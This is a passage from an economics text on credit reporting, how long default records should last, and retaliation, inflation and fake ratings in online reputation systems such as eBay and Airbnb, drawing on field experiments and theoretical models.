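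Brown and Zehnder (2007), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, created a credit market in a laboratory, where nobody could force borrowers to repay. Without a credit register, the market collapsed when lenders and borrowers could not deal with each other repeatedly, because lenders expected defaults. Adding a register substantially raised both repayment and lending. When repeated dealing was possible, the register had a negligible effect on repayment because borrowers already repaid to keep their lender. It also led to fewer lasting relationships and reduced what lenders could earn from them. A bureau should therefore raise repayment most among borrowers who change lenders often.

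In Guatemala, de Janvry and colleagues could observe the effect of screening almost in isolation. Genesis, one of the credit bureau's three founding lenders, connected its 39 branches between August 2001 and January 2003 without telling its customers. None of the 184 customers surveyed in 2003 knew that lenders were sharing information, so changes in repayment up to then must have come almost entirely from the lender's choices. Genesis did not connect its branches in random order, but the branches that joined early had not been improving faster than the others before they joined.

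The bureau led to a large turnover of customers. Among individual borrowers, the share who left after a loan rose by about 14 percentage points, from 51 percent, and the share of loans that went to newcomers rose by about as much, from 42 percent. Newcomers' loans were 24 percent less likely to incur large late fees, though no less likely to be more than two months overdue. Newcomers were also 53 percent more likely to come back for another loan. Existing individual customers received larger loans, and their repayment got worse. Their repayment may have worsened partly because Genesis had kept people who had just had an unusually good period.

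### What happened when borrowers found out

In 2004 de Janvry and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether borrowers would behave differently if they knew about the bureau. They studied 1,040 groups whose members borrowed together, in seven branches, and invited 573 of them, chosen at random, to a session about the bureau. Across the branches, an average of 62 percent of those invited came. Many sessions took place partway through a loan, when a group could no longer change its members.

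In groups of two to five people, the share of loans with a late final payment fell by 10 percentage points, from about 20 percent. Larger groups, known as communal banks, did not improve significantly. Crediref recorded only whether the whole group had paid, so each member of a large group had less influence on the group's file. The larger groups also had little room to improve, since fewer than 5 percent of their loans defaulted.

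The 10-point fall may be an overestimate. The invited groups had repaid slightly better even before the sessions, and the comparison of final payments does not correct for this. A comparison that corrects for it showed a 6-point fall in late repayment on the small groups' later loans, but it included only 181 loans made after the sessions. Some groups had replaced members by then, so part of that fall may come from groups screening their own members. On the other hand, Genesis had already used the bureau to drop many of its worst customers, who might have improved most if they had known about the bureau earlier.

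Knowing about the bureau also changed whom people wanted in their groups. Women's share of those who left the small groups was 17 percentage points higher after the sessions. De Janvry and colleagues suggest that this was because the bureau recorded every missed instalment, while Genesis cared mainly about the final payment. Groups with more women seemed to miss more instalments but were less often seriously late at the end. If they are right, some women lost access to loans because the bureau recorded missed instalments that their own lender had largely ignored.

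In *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, Liao, Martin and colleagues (2022) used text messages to test whether the threat of credit reporting makes borrowers in China repay. They worked with Quant Group, an online platform that arranged three-month loans of about 3,000 yuan. All the loans in the experiments came from a lender that reported to the central bank's credit register, but the platform's contracts did not make this clear. The experiments varied only whether borrowers received a message warning them about the reporting.

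| When the warning came | Borrowers | Borrowers warned | Effect on defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| After they had decided to borrow | 1,464 | 332 | 7 points lower |
| Before they decided | 2,631 | 1,189 | 3.7 points lower |

About 11.4 percent of loans defaulted overall, so both effects are large. The first experiment is a cleaner test of discipline than the one in Guatemala because everyone had the same lender and the warning came after the decision to borrow, so it could not change who borrowed. The warning may still have worked partly by making the lender seem more serious about collecting.

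Applicants warned before taking the loan were 4.1 percentage points more likely to take it. Liao and colleagues think these applicants hoped that a good record would get them cheaper credit from other lenders. The early warning did not reduce defaults more than the late one, so screening out people who did not intend to repay seems to have added little to its effect. But only 332 people received the late warning, so the experiments could easily have missed a small screening effect.

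### Who changed their behaviour?

A record deters default only if lenders can connect it to the right person. In rural Malawi, where many people had no identity documents, a defaulter could apply again under another name. *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, by Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), tested whether fingerprints would help. Their experiment covered 3,206 farmers in 214 clubs who applied for loans to grow paprika. All of them heard a talk on the importance of a good credit history, and about half the clubs, chosen at random, also gave fingerprints. Of the farmers, 1,147 ended up borrowing, with an average loan of about $117.

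Giné and colleagues predicted how likely each farmer was to repay from age, past borrowing and other characteristics. Among the riskiest fifth, farmers with fingerprints on file had repaid 92.2 percent of their loans two months after the due date, compared with 66.7 percent for those without. Among the remaining farmers, fingerprinting made no clear difference, since most repaid anyway. Across all borrowers, the share of the loan repaid was about 4 percentage points higher with fingerprinting, a difference that could be due to chance.

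The gap among the riskiest farmers is probably real, but may be smaller than estimated. Giné and colleagues based their predictions on how the farmers who were not fingerprinted had repaid, so some of those farmers may have been placed in the riskiest fifth partly because they happened to repay badly. That would make the fingerprinted farmers in that fifth look better by comparison. The same problem would make fingerprinting look slightly harmful among the safest farmers, as it does in some of the estimates.

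The lender's staff approved and monitored both kinds of clubs in the same way, so the change came from the farmers. The riskiest farmers seem to have taken smaller loans and used more of their land for paprika. The crop's only major buyer passed the proceeds to the lender to cover the debt. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from farmers borrowing more cautiously.

However, this is only partly evidence for community enforcement. Malawi had no credit bureau, although the farmers heard that other lenders could look up their history. The lender in the experiment was the largest source of formal credit in the area. Farmers may have feared mainly that this lender would recognise them next time and refuse them a loan, which is bilateral punishment.

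The prospect of future credit may be a weaker incentive for borrowers who have already fallen behind. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* reports on an experiment with digital loans in sub-Saharan Africa. Telling overdue borrowers that they could regain access to credit by repaying hardly changed how much the lender collected. Offering them a repayment plan raised the share making any payment from 16 percent to 25 percent. Many overdue borrowers probably wanted to repay but could not afford to do it all at once.

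### Mistakes in the files

Credit files often contain errors. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers, about a fifth got a bureau to correct at least one of their reports, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category as a result. Files can also be incomplete. Kumar's *Know Thyself* cites a 2004 finding that 46 percent of American credit reports lacked a credit limit, without which a lender cannot tell how close a borrower is to using up the available credit.

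In Guatemala, a careful borrower whose partner missed a payment got the same record as the partner, so a file could be accurate but misleading. Similarly, an honest player in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model gets a failure on their record for dealing with a defector.

Errors harm the people they affect and weaken the deterrent for everyone else. Suppose the banks in the example above share only defaults, and the bureau wrongly lists one in twenty of the borrowers who repaid. Nearly four of the 72 able borrowers who repaid will then owe 183 on their second loan instead of 125. Since the list now contains more good borrowers, the banks charge real defaulters 183 instead of 194. Because defaulters owe less and some borrowers who repaid owe more, the average difference between the two groups falls from 69 to 55. Bureaus can limit the harm by correcting mistakes and deleting old defaults.

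### Lenders who punish for their own benefit

Lenders refuse defaulters or charge them more to protect their own money, much as the merchants in Greif's model avoid known cheats. In Padilla and Pagano's model, the bank charges an able defaulter 194 even though it knows he is a good risk, because his record keeps him from borrowing elsewhere.

But this also means that the punishment depends on what lenders can gain from a new loan, however much harm the default did. A lender has no reason to turn a borrower away if it thinks the default was bad luck, or if it can take a house or a crop when the borrower defaults again. Someone with good security to offer may therefore default on an unsecured loan and still find another lender.

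## Should bad records expire?

Keeping defaults on file forever does the most to deter people who still have a clean record. But people whose record is already bad have little to lose by defaulting again, and lenders miss out on business with those who have since become reliable. Erasing old defaults eases both problems, but it also weakens the deterrent against defaulting in the first place.

The US Congress heard arguments for and against erasing old defaults before it passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, as *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2014) recounts. Supporters said people need a fresh start, old information may be unreliable, and computers had limited storage space. Opponents expected less repayment, more fraud and stricter lending, and thought honest borrowers would pay for dishonest ones.

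### How long bureaus keep defaults

The Act lets US credit bureaus report a bankruptcy for up to ten years and most other negative information for up to seven. Sweden's limit is three years. In Finland, the record disappears as soon as the borrower repays, according to *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014). Of the 113 countries that had credit bureaus in January 2007, more than 90 percent set a time limit. Elul and Gottardi found that countries with a limit tended to have more private credit relative to the size of their economies, but these countries may also differ from the rest in many other ways.

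Medical debts are a special case, since people rarely choose to incur them. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2010 that would have stopped credit bureaus from counting medical debts that people had already paid, but it did not become law. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, adopted a rule to remove medical debts from the credit reports that lenders use. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that July.

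### The shortest exclusion that deters

In *Community Enforcement of Trust*, Bhaskar and Thomas (2018) work out how long a default needs to count against a borrower. In their model, each borrower meets a new lender every period. Some borrowers default through bad luck, and lenders cannot tell them from those who chose to default. Suppose for now that lenders refuse every defaulter for a fixed number of periods and then treat her as if she had never defaulted.

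Let a loan be worth 1 on average to a borrower who means to repay, and let one in ten such borrowers default through bad luck. A borrower who could repay gains an extra 2.5 by defaulting, and δ is again 0.95. If lenders refuse defaulters for four periods, the value V of a clean record satisfies

V = 1 + 0.95 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.95⁴V),

which gives 14.8. A default lowers what the borrower can expect from next period on to 0.95⁴ × 14.8, or 12.0. The difference is worth 2.6 today, slightly more than she gains by defaulting.

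| Lenders refuse a defaulter for | Value of a clean record | Cost of a default | Borrowers with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 18.3 | 0.9 | 91% |
| 3 periods | 15.7 | 2.1 | 77% |
| 4 periods | 14.8 | 2.6 | 71% |
| 10 periods | 11.3 | 4.3 | 50% |
| Ever | 6.9 | 6.6 | 0% eventually |

The table assumes that borrowers repay whenever they can, but they would rather default if the exclusion lasted three periods or fewer. Four periods is therefore the shortest exclusion that gets them to repay. A longer one prevents no further defaults, because the only borrowers still defaulting are those whose bad luck leaves them unable to repay. If lenders never forgave a default, a clean record would be worth less than half as much, even to someone who always meant to repay.

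### Why it can help to hide the date

Lenders may not be willing to refuse defaulters for the full four periods. Suppose they can see everything a borrower did in the last four periods, including when she defaulted. Lucia defaulted four periods ago. If she gets a loan now and repays it, her record will be clean next period. If she defaults, lenders will refuse her for another four periods. A borrower with a clean record faces the same choice and repays, so Lucia will repay too. A lender who can see the date of her default will therefore lend to her.

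But if every lender does this, exclusion lasts only three periods. A default then costs 2.1, which is less than 2.5, so borrowers with clean records default and lending stops. A longer memory doesn't help. If lenders could see ten periods back, they would make an exception for borrowers in the tenth period of exclusion, which would make it safe to lend to those in the ninth, and so on until exclusion was too short to deter anyone. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that lending breaks down for any finite memory that lenders can see in full. (They consider only equilibria that survive small random differences in people's payoffs.)

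Lending can survive if lenders see only a flag showing whether a borrower defaulted in the last four periods. A quarter of flagged borrowers are in their last period of exclusion and would repay a loan, but the others would default. Someone with two periods left, for example, loses only 1.9 by starting her exclusion again. A lender who earns 1 from a borrower who repays and loses l on one who defaults will refuse flagged borrowers if l is more than one third. Lenders usually lose far more than that when a borrower keeps the money, so they have good reason to refuse.

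If loans are so profitable that l is below one third, the flag can last longer. Alternatively, lenders can lend to some flagged borrowers. Many of these borrowers default again and restart their exclusion, which keeps the flagged group risky enough to make lenders cautious. Borrowers do as well as before, but lenders may earn little because so many borrowers are flagged.

Swedish credit files come close to such a flag. Bos and Nakamura explain that the files show whether someone has an arrear, an unpaid debt or fine that a bank or the authorities have reported, but not when it arose. The credit score in the file improves somewhat as an arrear ages, so lenders can still learn a little about its age. Lending need not collapse where files show dates, because real borrowers also differ in how risky they are. Bhaskar and Thomas note that risky people make up a larger share of those with a flag,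 which gives lenders another reason to avoid the whole group.

### How a fresh start can make defaulters more reliable

Bhaskar and Thomas want to keep lenders from forgiving too early. Elul and Gottardi instead ask whether people who have defaulted would behave better if lenders did not know about the default.

In their example, entrepreneurs borrow 1 each period for a project that returns either 3 or nothing. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed, so a default reveals that the borrower is risky. Risky entrepreneurs succeed 43 percent of the time if they work hard, which costs them 0.15, and about 33 percent of the time if they don't.

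A lender who knew this would have to charge at least 2.33 to break even, leaving the entrepreneur at most 0.67 from a success. Working hard would raise his chance of success by only about 10 percentage points, which is worth less than 0.07 to him, so he would not do it. Without hard work the project is not worth financing at any price, so nobody will lend to him again.

If the bureau erases the default, lenders cannot distinguish him from borrowers who never failed. If they think he is as likely to be safe as risky, they can charge 1.40, which leaves him 1.60 from a success, enough to make hard work worthwhile. He also has a clean record to protect, so he would work hard even if lenders thought there was only about a one in ten chance that he was safe, as long as they remembered later defaults. Safe entrepreneurs pay for this through higher interest rates.

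When 5 percent of new entrepreneurs are safe, total gains are highest if the bureau immediately erases 63.5 percent of defaults, chosen at random. For borrowers' incentives, this is roughly equivalent to erasing every default after nine periods. But erasing defaults also makes hard work less attractive, because the punishment for default is milder and borrowers with clean records are a riskier group. Risky entrepreneurs therefore start working hard only after two successes, instead of one.

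Forgetting defaults does not always help. If hard work is too burdensome, risky entrepreneurs never do it, and giving them a second chance only finances more bad projects. If hard work guaranteed success, only people who had not tried would default, and there would be no reason to forgive them. Elul and Gottardi's case for forgetting therefore depends on people sometimes defaulting through bad luck. Even then, a bureau should rarely forget every default at once. Governments have to impose the limit because no lender would voluntarily ignore a default it knew about.

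### Should good records last as long as bad ones?

In Elul and Gottardi's model, entrepreneurs are either safe or risky for life. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) studies sellers whose quality changes, for example because a business gets new managers.

Suppose 40 percent of sellers are good at any time. A good product is worth 2 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. Buyers will therefore pay enough to cover the seller's cost only if they think the seller has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. After each sale, the buyer leaves an honest review.

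A seller who gets a bad review may improve later, but the chance that he is good never rises above the average of 40 percent. If buyers can see his whole history, none of them will buy from him again, so he can never earn a better review. Every seller turns bad at some point, so eventually nobody trades, even if buyers start out knowing exactly who is good.

A platform can prevent this by deleting bad reviews after a while. The seller then looks like any other seller without reviews, and buyers will try him if enough of that group are good. Suppose each seller gets a chance to sell about once a year, and his quality may change about every two years. According to Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas, bad reviews must stay up for at least seven months, or the group without reviews will contain too many bad sellers. Total gains are highest if bad reviews last 3.1 years. By then the chance that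 the seller is good has recovered to 32 percent. Buyers who try him will still lose on average, but later buyers will learn from the next review whether he has improved.

Good reviews have to disappear sooner than bad ones because they let good sellers stand out, which makes sellers without reviews look worse. In the example, if bad reviews last 3.1 years, buyers stop trusting sellers without reviews once good reviews last longer than about eight months. Good reviews also tend to be replaced as they expire, because they bring in sales that lead to new ones. Keeping bad reviews longer therefore can't make up for the harm of keeping good ones too long.

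Elul and Gottardi recommend almost the opposite: erase defaults and keep successes. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show that such a policy would close the market in their model when the average seller is not worth dealing with. When the average seller is good enough, many policies can keep trade going. Most consumer credit is probably closer to this case, since lenders can usually profit from a typical borrower. The advice to delete good records quickly seems more useful for markets with many unreliable newcomers.

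### What people with old defaults gain

In the United States, deleting a bankruptcy from a person's credit file makes it easier for them to borrow. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, compared people whose bankruptcy had just been deleted with others who had similar credit scores. Elul and Gottardi report that among people with few other problems on file, scores rose by 19 percent and credit card limits by $1,800. But these people later defaulted more often than others with similar scores who had never gone bankrupt. The deleted information was still useful to lenders, and Musto concluded that the time limit on reporting bankruptcies did harm.

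*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) also followed Americans whose bankruptcies disappeared from their credit files. Bhaskar and Thomas report that the rise in credit scores implied a fall in default risk of 3 percentage points, from 32 percent. People's behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in the same quarter that the flag came off, so lenders must have lost information. Dobbie and colleagues found that people borrowed more afterwards, but their employment and earnings did not noticeably rise.

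Swedes whose last arrear was removed from their credit file did better than the Americans in Musto's study. Bos and Nakamura used a random sample of 15,683 people from a leading credit bureau. The bureau's score estimates a person's probability of default, and it fell by an average of 14 percentage points when the person's file became clean. Loan applications nearly doubled, and total credit limits grew by more than half over the following months. The Swedes' scores were still much better two and a half years later, whereas the Americans' gains had reversed.

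One reason may be that Swedish arrears are often minor. They include unpaid parking tickets, and a claim of 100 kronor, about $13, is enough to create a record. Lenders learn much less from a forgotten fine than from a bankruptcy. Restoring borrowers' access to credit may also have encouraged them to protect it, as in Elul and Gottardi's model, but the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

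Employers, landlords and phone companies in Sweden may also turn away people with arrears on file. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, by Bos, Breza and Liberman, used a change in how long arrears stayed on file to estimate the effect on work. Among people who had trouble getting ordinary loans and jobs, an extra year with a bad record reduced wages by $1,000 and borrowing by only a quarter as much. Most of the measured cost for this group therefore came from employers, to whom they owed nothing. No similar effect was found in the United States, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who has the record and how employers use it.

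### What everyone else loses

When a bureau erases defaults, lenders become less sure about people who never defaulted. The largest test came in February 2012, when Chile's Congress ordered bureaus to stop reporting defaults for everyone whose defaults at the end of 2011 totalled less than 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000. The order covered 2.8 million people, or 21 percent of adults, including 84 percent of bank borrowers in default. Their files then looked the same as those of people who had never defaulted.

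In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues used data on every bank borrower in Chile to estimate the default risk lenders could predict with and without the deleted information. Without it, predicted default fell most for poorer people who had defaulted and rose most for poorer people who had not. Much of the burden of deletion therefore fell on poor borrowers who had not defaulted, because they now looked riskier than they were. If lenders charged them more or refused them, they lost some of the benefit of having repaid.

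Swedish banks also became more cautious when they expected to lose information. Until October 2003, the bureau deleted arrears at the end of the calendar year in which they turned three years old, so they stayed on file for about three and a half years on average. From then on, it deleted each one after exactly three years. The government announced the change in March 2003. Bos and Nakamura found that after the announcement, banks began to demand better credit scores from new borrowers, although applicants' average score had hardly changed.

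Total unsecured lending nevertheless continued to rise, and a smaller share of people had arrears on file. This fits Elul and Gottardi's prediction that forgetting can increase lending even as banks raise their standards. But lending was already growing quickly before the change, so it might have risen just as much anyway.

### Whether people default more often

Chile's deletion of default records shows little about deterrence, because it happened only once and bureaus kept recording new defaults. Borrowers would have become less careful only if they expected the government to delete records again.

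The theory is clearer about how forgetting affects people who have not yet cheated. Li and Lukyanov extend their one-mark model so that some marks disappear before the next partner can see them. With g = 0.5 and 60 percent of people honest, all selfish young people still cooperate with unmarked partners when up to 22 percent of marks disappear, and none do when 44 percent or more disappear. People in this model have only one more meeting after getting a mark, so a fresh start cannot improve their later behaviour, and the example shows only how forgetting weakens deterrence.

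The evidence from Sweden is mixed. Bos and Nakamura compared two groups of people. Those who got an arrear between January and August 2000 had it on file for about three years and five months, while those who got one in the same months of 2001 had it on file for exactly three years. The second group defaulted somewhat more often after their files became clean. By then both groups faced the same three-year rule for any new arrear, so fully informed people should have behaved alike. Bos and Nakamura suggest that people learned from their own experience how long the punishment lasts. But the groups got their arrears a year apart, so economic conditions may explain some of the difference.

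Across the whole random sample, new arrears became slightly less common after October 2003. Stricter lending probably contributed, and it may also have given borrowers more reason to keep a clean record. Elul and Gottardi, citing an earlier draft of the study, report that defaults rose overall, so the small decline deserves little weight. The change shortened the average record by only about six months, and a larger cut might have weakened deterrence much more.

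## What goes wrong when trading partners write each other's records?

Borrowers can't put a mark on their bank's file, but buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and each could answer a bad rating with another. This gave people a reason to leave ratings, but it also discouraged honest ones.

### Why anyone leaves a rating

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) describes how eBay's system worked until spring 2007. After a sale, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and the rating appeared on the site immediately. A trader's feedback score was the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. Buyers paid before sellers shipped the goods, so buyers needed the other side's record more than sellers did. But about 65 percent of traders had both bought and sold, and the score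 combined their ratings from both roles, so most buyers also had a record to protect.

Ratings mainly help other people, yet buyers and sellers each left one after about 70 percent of sales. Bolton and colleagues studied 700,000 sales in seven countries and found that many people left a rating to get one, or because they had got one. Both sides left ratings in 64 percent of sales, compared with the 49 percent expected if they had decided independently. Sellers left a rating 87 percent of the time if the buyer had already done so, and 51 percent of the time if not. Sellers often wrote to buyers after a smooth sale, promising a positive rating in return for one.

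### What a good record is worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with John Swanson, who sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a feedback score above 2,000. He put together 200 matched pairs of lots. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities, with the same service for both. Buyers took 63 percent of the lots under his usual name and 56 percent of the others. Allowing for unsold lots, the paper estimates that buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more to the established seller, but the estimate is imprecise, with a range from roughly zero to almost 19 percent.

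Some of this premium may have come from buyers' own experience with Swanson. People who had rated him before the experiment made up 24 percent of the bidders on his usual lots and 11 percent of those on the new sellers' lots, counted lot by lot.

Even a premium of 8 percent could keep a seller like Swanson honest. If he makes one sale per period and δ is 0.95, losing the premium forever would cost him about one and a half times the price of a lot. Keeping one lot instead of sending it would save him less than its price. But this deters him only if a single offence ends his premium for good, and one more complaint hardly changes a score of 2,000.

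Buyers did not seem to notice complaints about new sellers either. Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new identities one or two negative ratings and had Swanson sell 35 more pairs of lots. The identities with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no clear difference in price. The test was small, but buyers were probably ignoring useful information. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a spotless record got a neutral or negative rating in 0.7 percent of sales, compared with 2.5 percent for similar sellers with one earlier bad rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the score on the listing without clicking through to the details.

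Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed real sellers over time and found a much larger effect. A seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week afterwards. If those rates lasted four weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 72 instead of 122. Later negative ratings came 25 percent faster than the first and did much less harm.

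A seller whose record is already damaged has less reason to avoid the next complaint, which could explain why later ones came faster. But some sellers may have been getting worse, which would have both reduced their sales and brought complaints. The way eBay displayed ratings also mattered. According to Resnick and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after 2003, when eBay began showing a percentage beside the score.

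### How retaliation silences buyers

When a buyer left a negative rating under the old system, the seller responded with a negative one 46.8 percent of the time. When both sides left negative ratings, the seller had nearly always gone second. Bolton and colleagues found that when sellers left a negative rating, they typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, compared with three days after receiving a positive one.

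Some sellers who retaliated were probably just angry. Others may have wanted something to bargain with, because eBay would remove both ratings if the two sides agreed. Retaliation could also discourage future complaints, since later buyers could see how a seller had treated people who complained. Such a seller was using ratings meant to record broken deals to build a reputation for punishing complaints.

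When both sides rated a sale, both ratings were bad only about 1 percent of the time. But the threat of retaliation affected many more people. Two thirds of eBay users with ratings had a perfect record, even though Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 percent of sales.

Missing ratings can hide bad service. Suppose 80 percent of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating, only 10 percent of dissatisfied buyers leave a negative one, and the rest leave no rating.

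| Per 100 sales | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied buyers | 10 | 30 |
| Positive ratings | 72 | 56 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 3 |
| No rating | 27 | 41 |
| Positive share of ratings | 98.6% | 94.9% |

The careless seller disappoints three times as many buyers, but the two sellers' scores differ by less than four percentage points. A platform could show the difference more clearly by reporting positive ratings as a share of all sales, which would be 56 percent for the careless seller and 72 percent for the other. As in Pei's model of records that players can edit, it helps to know how many deals are missing from the record.

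People also withhold criticism for reasons other than fear of retaliation. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that eBay buyers complained much more often than they left negative ratings, even when sellers could not retaliate. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) describes an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. The additional reviews were more negative on average, so some bad experiences had been going unreported. However, the number of nights booked did not change, and the hosts' service did not measurably improve. More complete records may therefore do little to discipline sellers.

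### Keeping ratings out of reach of retaliation

A platform can prevent retaliation by making ratings blind, so that neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, switched to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, although average ratings did not clearly change. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which also used blind ratings, 18.7 percent of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4 percent on eBay in the United States. But trades may also have gone wrong more often in Brazil.

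Bolton and colleagues therefore compared rating systems in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid, and the seller then chose the quality of the item the winner received. The winner always paid, so a seller had no honest reason to leave a negative rating. One version used open ratings like eBay's, and another used blind ones. A third kept the open ratings but let the buyer add a private rating of quality, which others saw only as part of an average.

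| | Open | Blind | Open plus private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers leaving a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers leaving a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest score at which trusting the seller paid off | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in total gains from trade | | +16% | +27% |

Only the 27 percent gain was statistically significant. Both alternatives made scores more informative, which helped new sellers in particular, because buyers could safely trust someone with a score of 1. But people left fewer ratings in the blind version, where rating first could no longer prompt the other side to respond. Under blind rating, a seller who expects a bad rating can also withhold his own, which keeps both hidden until the deadline, and go on cheating other buyers in the meantime. The experiment did not test this weakness.

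eBay chose the third version. From 2007 buyers could also give sellers one to five stars for matters such as shipping speed, and the site displayed only averages of at least ten ratings. Some buyers used the stars to complain in secret. Of those who gave a seller one star on average, about 15 percent still left a positive open rating. Sellers answered such buyers with a negative rating only 0.4 percent of the time.

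Airbnb cannot simply stop hosts from criticising guests, because hosts need to know whom they are letting into their homes. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, report a large experiment in which some users saw each other's reviews immediately and others only after both had submitted one. Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and lowered ratings, as expected. It also led people to write more reviews, whereas blind ratings had reduced participation in the laboratory. Fradkin and colleagues think users were curious about the other person's review or wanted their own to appear. The students in the laboratory gave each other only a one-word rating, so they had less to be curious about.

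### When eBay sellers lost the power to retaliate

Retaliation through open ratings continued after eBay introduced the star ratings. In January 2008 eBay announced that sellers were retaliating eight times as often as buyers and that the practice had increased dramatically. That May, it stopped allowing sellers to leave negative ratings for buyers.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used the star ratings to measure how sellers responded. Buyers could already give stars without fear of retaliation, so the new rule gave them no obvious reason to rate more generously. The average for the same sellers still rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars, which was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th because most sellers' averages were very close together. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09 stars and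 the rest by 0.03.

Klein and colleagues also read 470 negative comments that buyers had left before the change. Buyers complained about poor communication in 43 percent of them and slow shipping in 12 percent, problems that sellers can fix fairly easily. In 38 percent, however, the buyer said nothing had arrived. The rule changed for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, but ratings had been nearly flat before May 2008 and began to rise immediately afterwards.

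These figures are good evidence of discipline because they track the same sellers over time. They do not measure the market's gain from buyers moving to better sellers, which Hui and colleagues count as screening.

### When nearly everyone scores near the top

In June 2008, an average of 4.75 stars put a seller in the middle of the group that Klein and colleagues followed. A year later, the same average put a seller barely above the bottom quarter. Part of the rise in ratings reflected better service, since disputes also fell after the change and many of the weaker sellers had left. But ratings can also rise when service has not improved, which is known as rating inflation.

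Inflated ratings mislead buyers who don't know what is normal. In June 2008, only a quarter of the sellers scored below 4.65 out of 5, so a score that sounds excellent was relatively low. Ratings also bunch together at the top of the scale, leaving the best sellers no room to stand out. Preventing retaliation doesn't solve this. Buyers on Amazon's German site had little to fear from sellers, yet 81.5 percent of their ratings were the highest possible.

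Sympathy may be one reason ratings rise. Holtz and Fradkin point out in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms use ratings to find struggling members and remove bad ones. A customer who knows that a driver could lose her work over a low rating may give five stars for an ordinary ride. The platform could show how a seller ranks against others, which would still tell buyers something after everyone's ratings had risen. But a low rating would then do more harm to the person receiving it, and customers might become even more reluctant to give one.

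### Ratings from people who do not exist

Retaliation distorts ratings from real trading partners, but other ratings come from people who had no honest deal to report. When eBay introduced feedback in 1996, any user could rate any other, whether or not they had traded. Counting only one rating of a seller from each account stops a friend from praising him a hundred times, but the seller can still open a hundred accounts and praise himself. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities like this to write or distort records.

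In 2000 eBay began to accept ratings only from the buyer and seller in a sale. This made false ratings more expensive but still possible. When Resnick and colleagues needed bad ratings for their experiment, they bought postcards from the new sellers through invented accounts and left complaints. Two of the complaints appeared within a minute of each other, from accounts with no record of their own, and the researchers later wondered whether buyers had found this suspicious.

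A seller who buys from himself gets the price back and loses only the platform's fee. Suppose the fee is $1.50 on a $15 lot. Copying Swanson's score of 2,000 would then cost $3,000, and the premium of 8 percent, worth about $1.20 per sale, would take 2,500 sales to cover it. Twenty false ratings would cost only $30, but they would probably earn no premium, because buyers paid no noticeable premium to Swanson's new identities, which had up to 17 positive ratings. False ratings are therefore most tempting where a few of them make a large difference, or where the seller plans to cheat on something expensive.

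Sellers can also earn a good score through genuine but irrelevant deals. In the early version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) suggest that good sellers may "buy" a reputation by collecting positive ratings as buyers, which on eBay counted as much as ratings for selling. Someone could build a good score by paying promptly for cheap items, then use it to sell something expensive to strangers. Separate scores for buying and selling would prevent this, and weighting each rating by price would make a good score harder to build from cheap deals.

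Reading reviews more carefully is unlikely to catch most false ones. Someone using a language model can produce a different, believable review for every false account with almost no effort, so varied wording is no longer good evidence that the reviewers are different people. Platforms have to check the purchases and identities behind the reviews. eBay's Chinese site did some of this by counting a rating toward a seller's score only if the buyer had proved who they were.

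### New names for old cheats

A seller with a bad record can also open a new account, a practice known as whitewashing. On eBay, anyone could register again with a score of zero. For the first 30 days, a sunglasses icon marked the account as new.

Resnick and colleagues cite *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), which argues that buyers must put sellers with no record at some disadvantage if bad sellers can easily start again. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, a boycott by everyone would reduce a cheat's future payoffs by 19. But if new names are free and people fully trust newcomers, the cheat can escape the boycott by changing names after each trade, and earn 1.5 each time while an honest trader earns 1.

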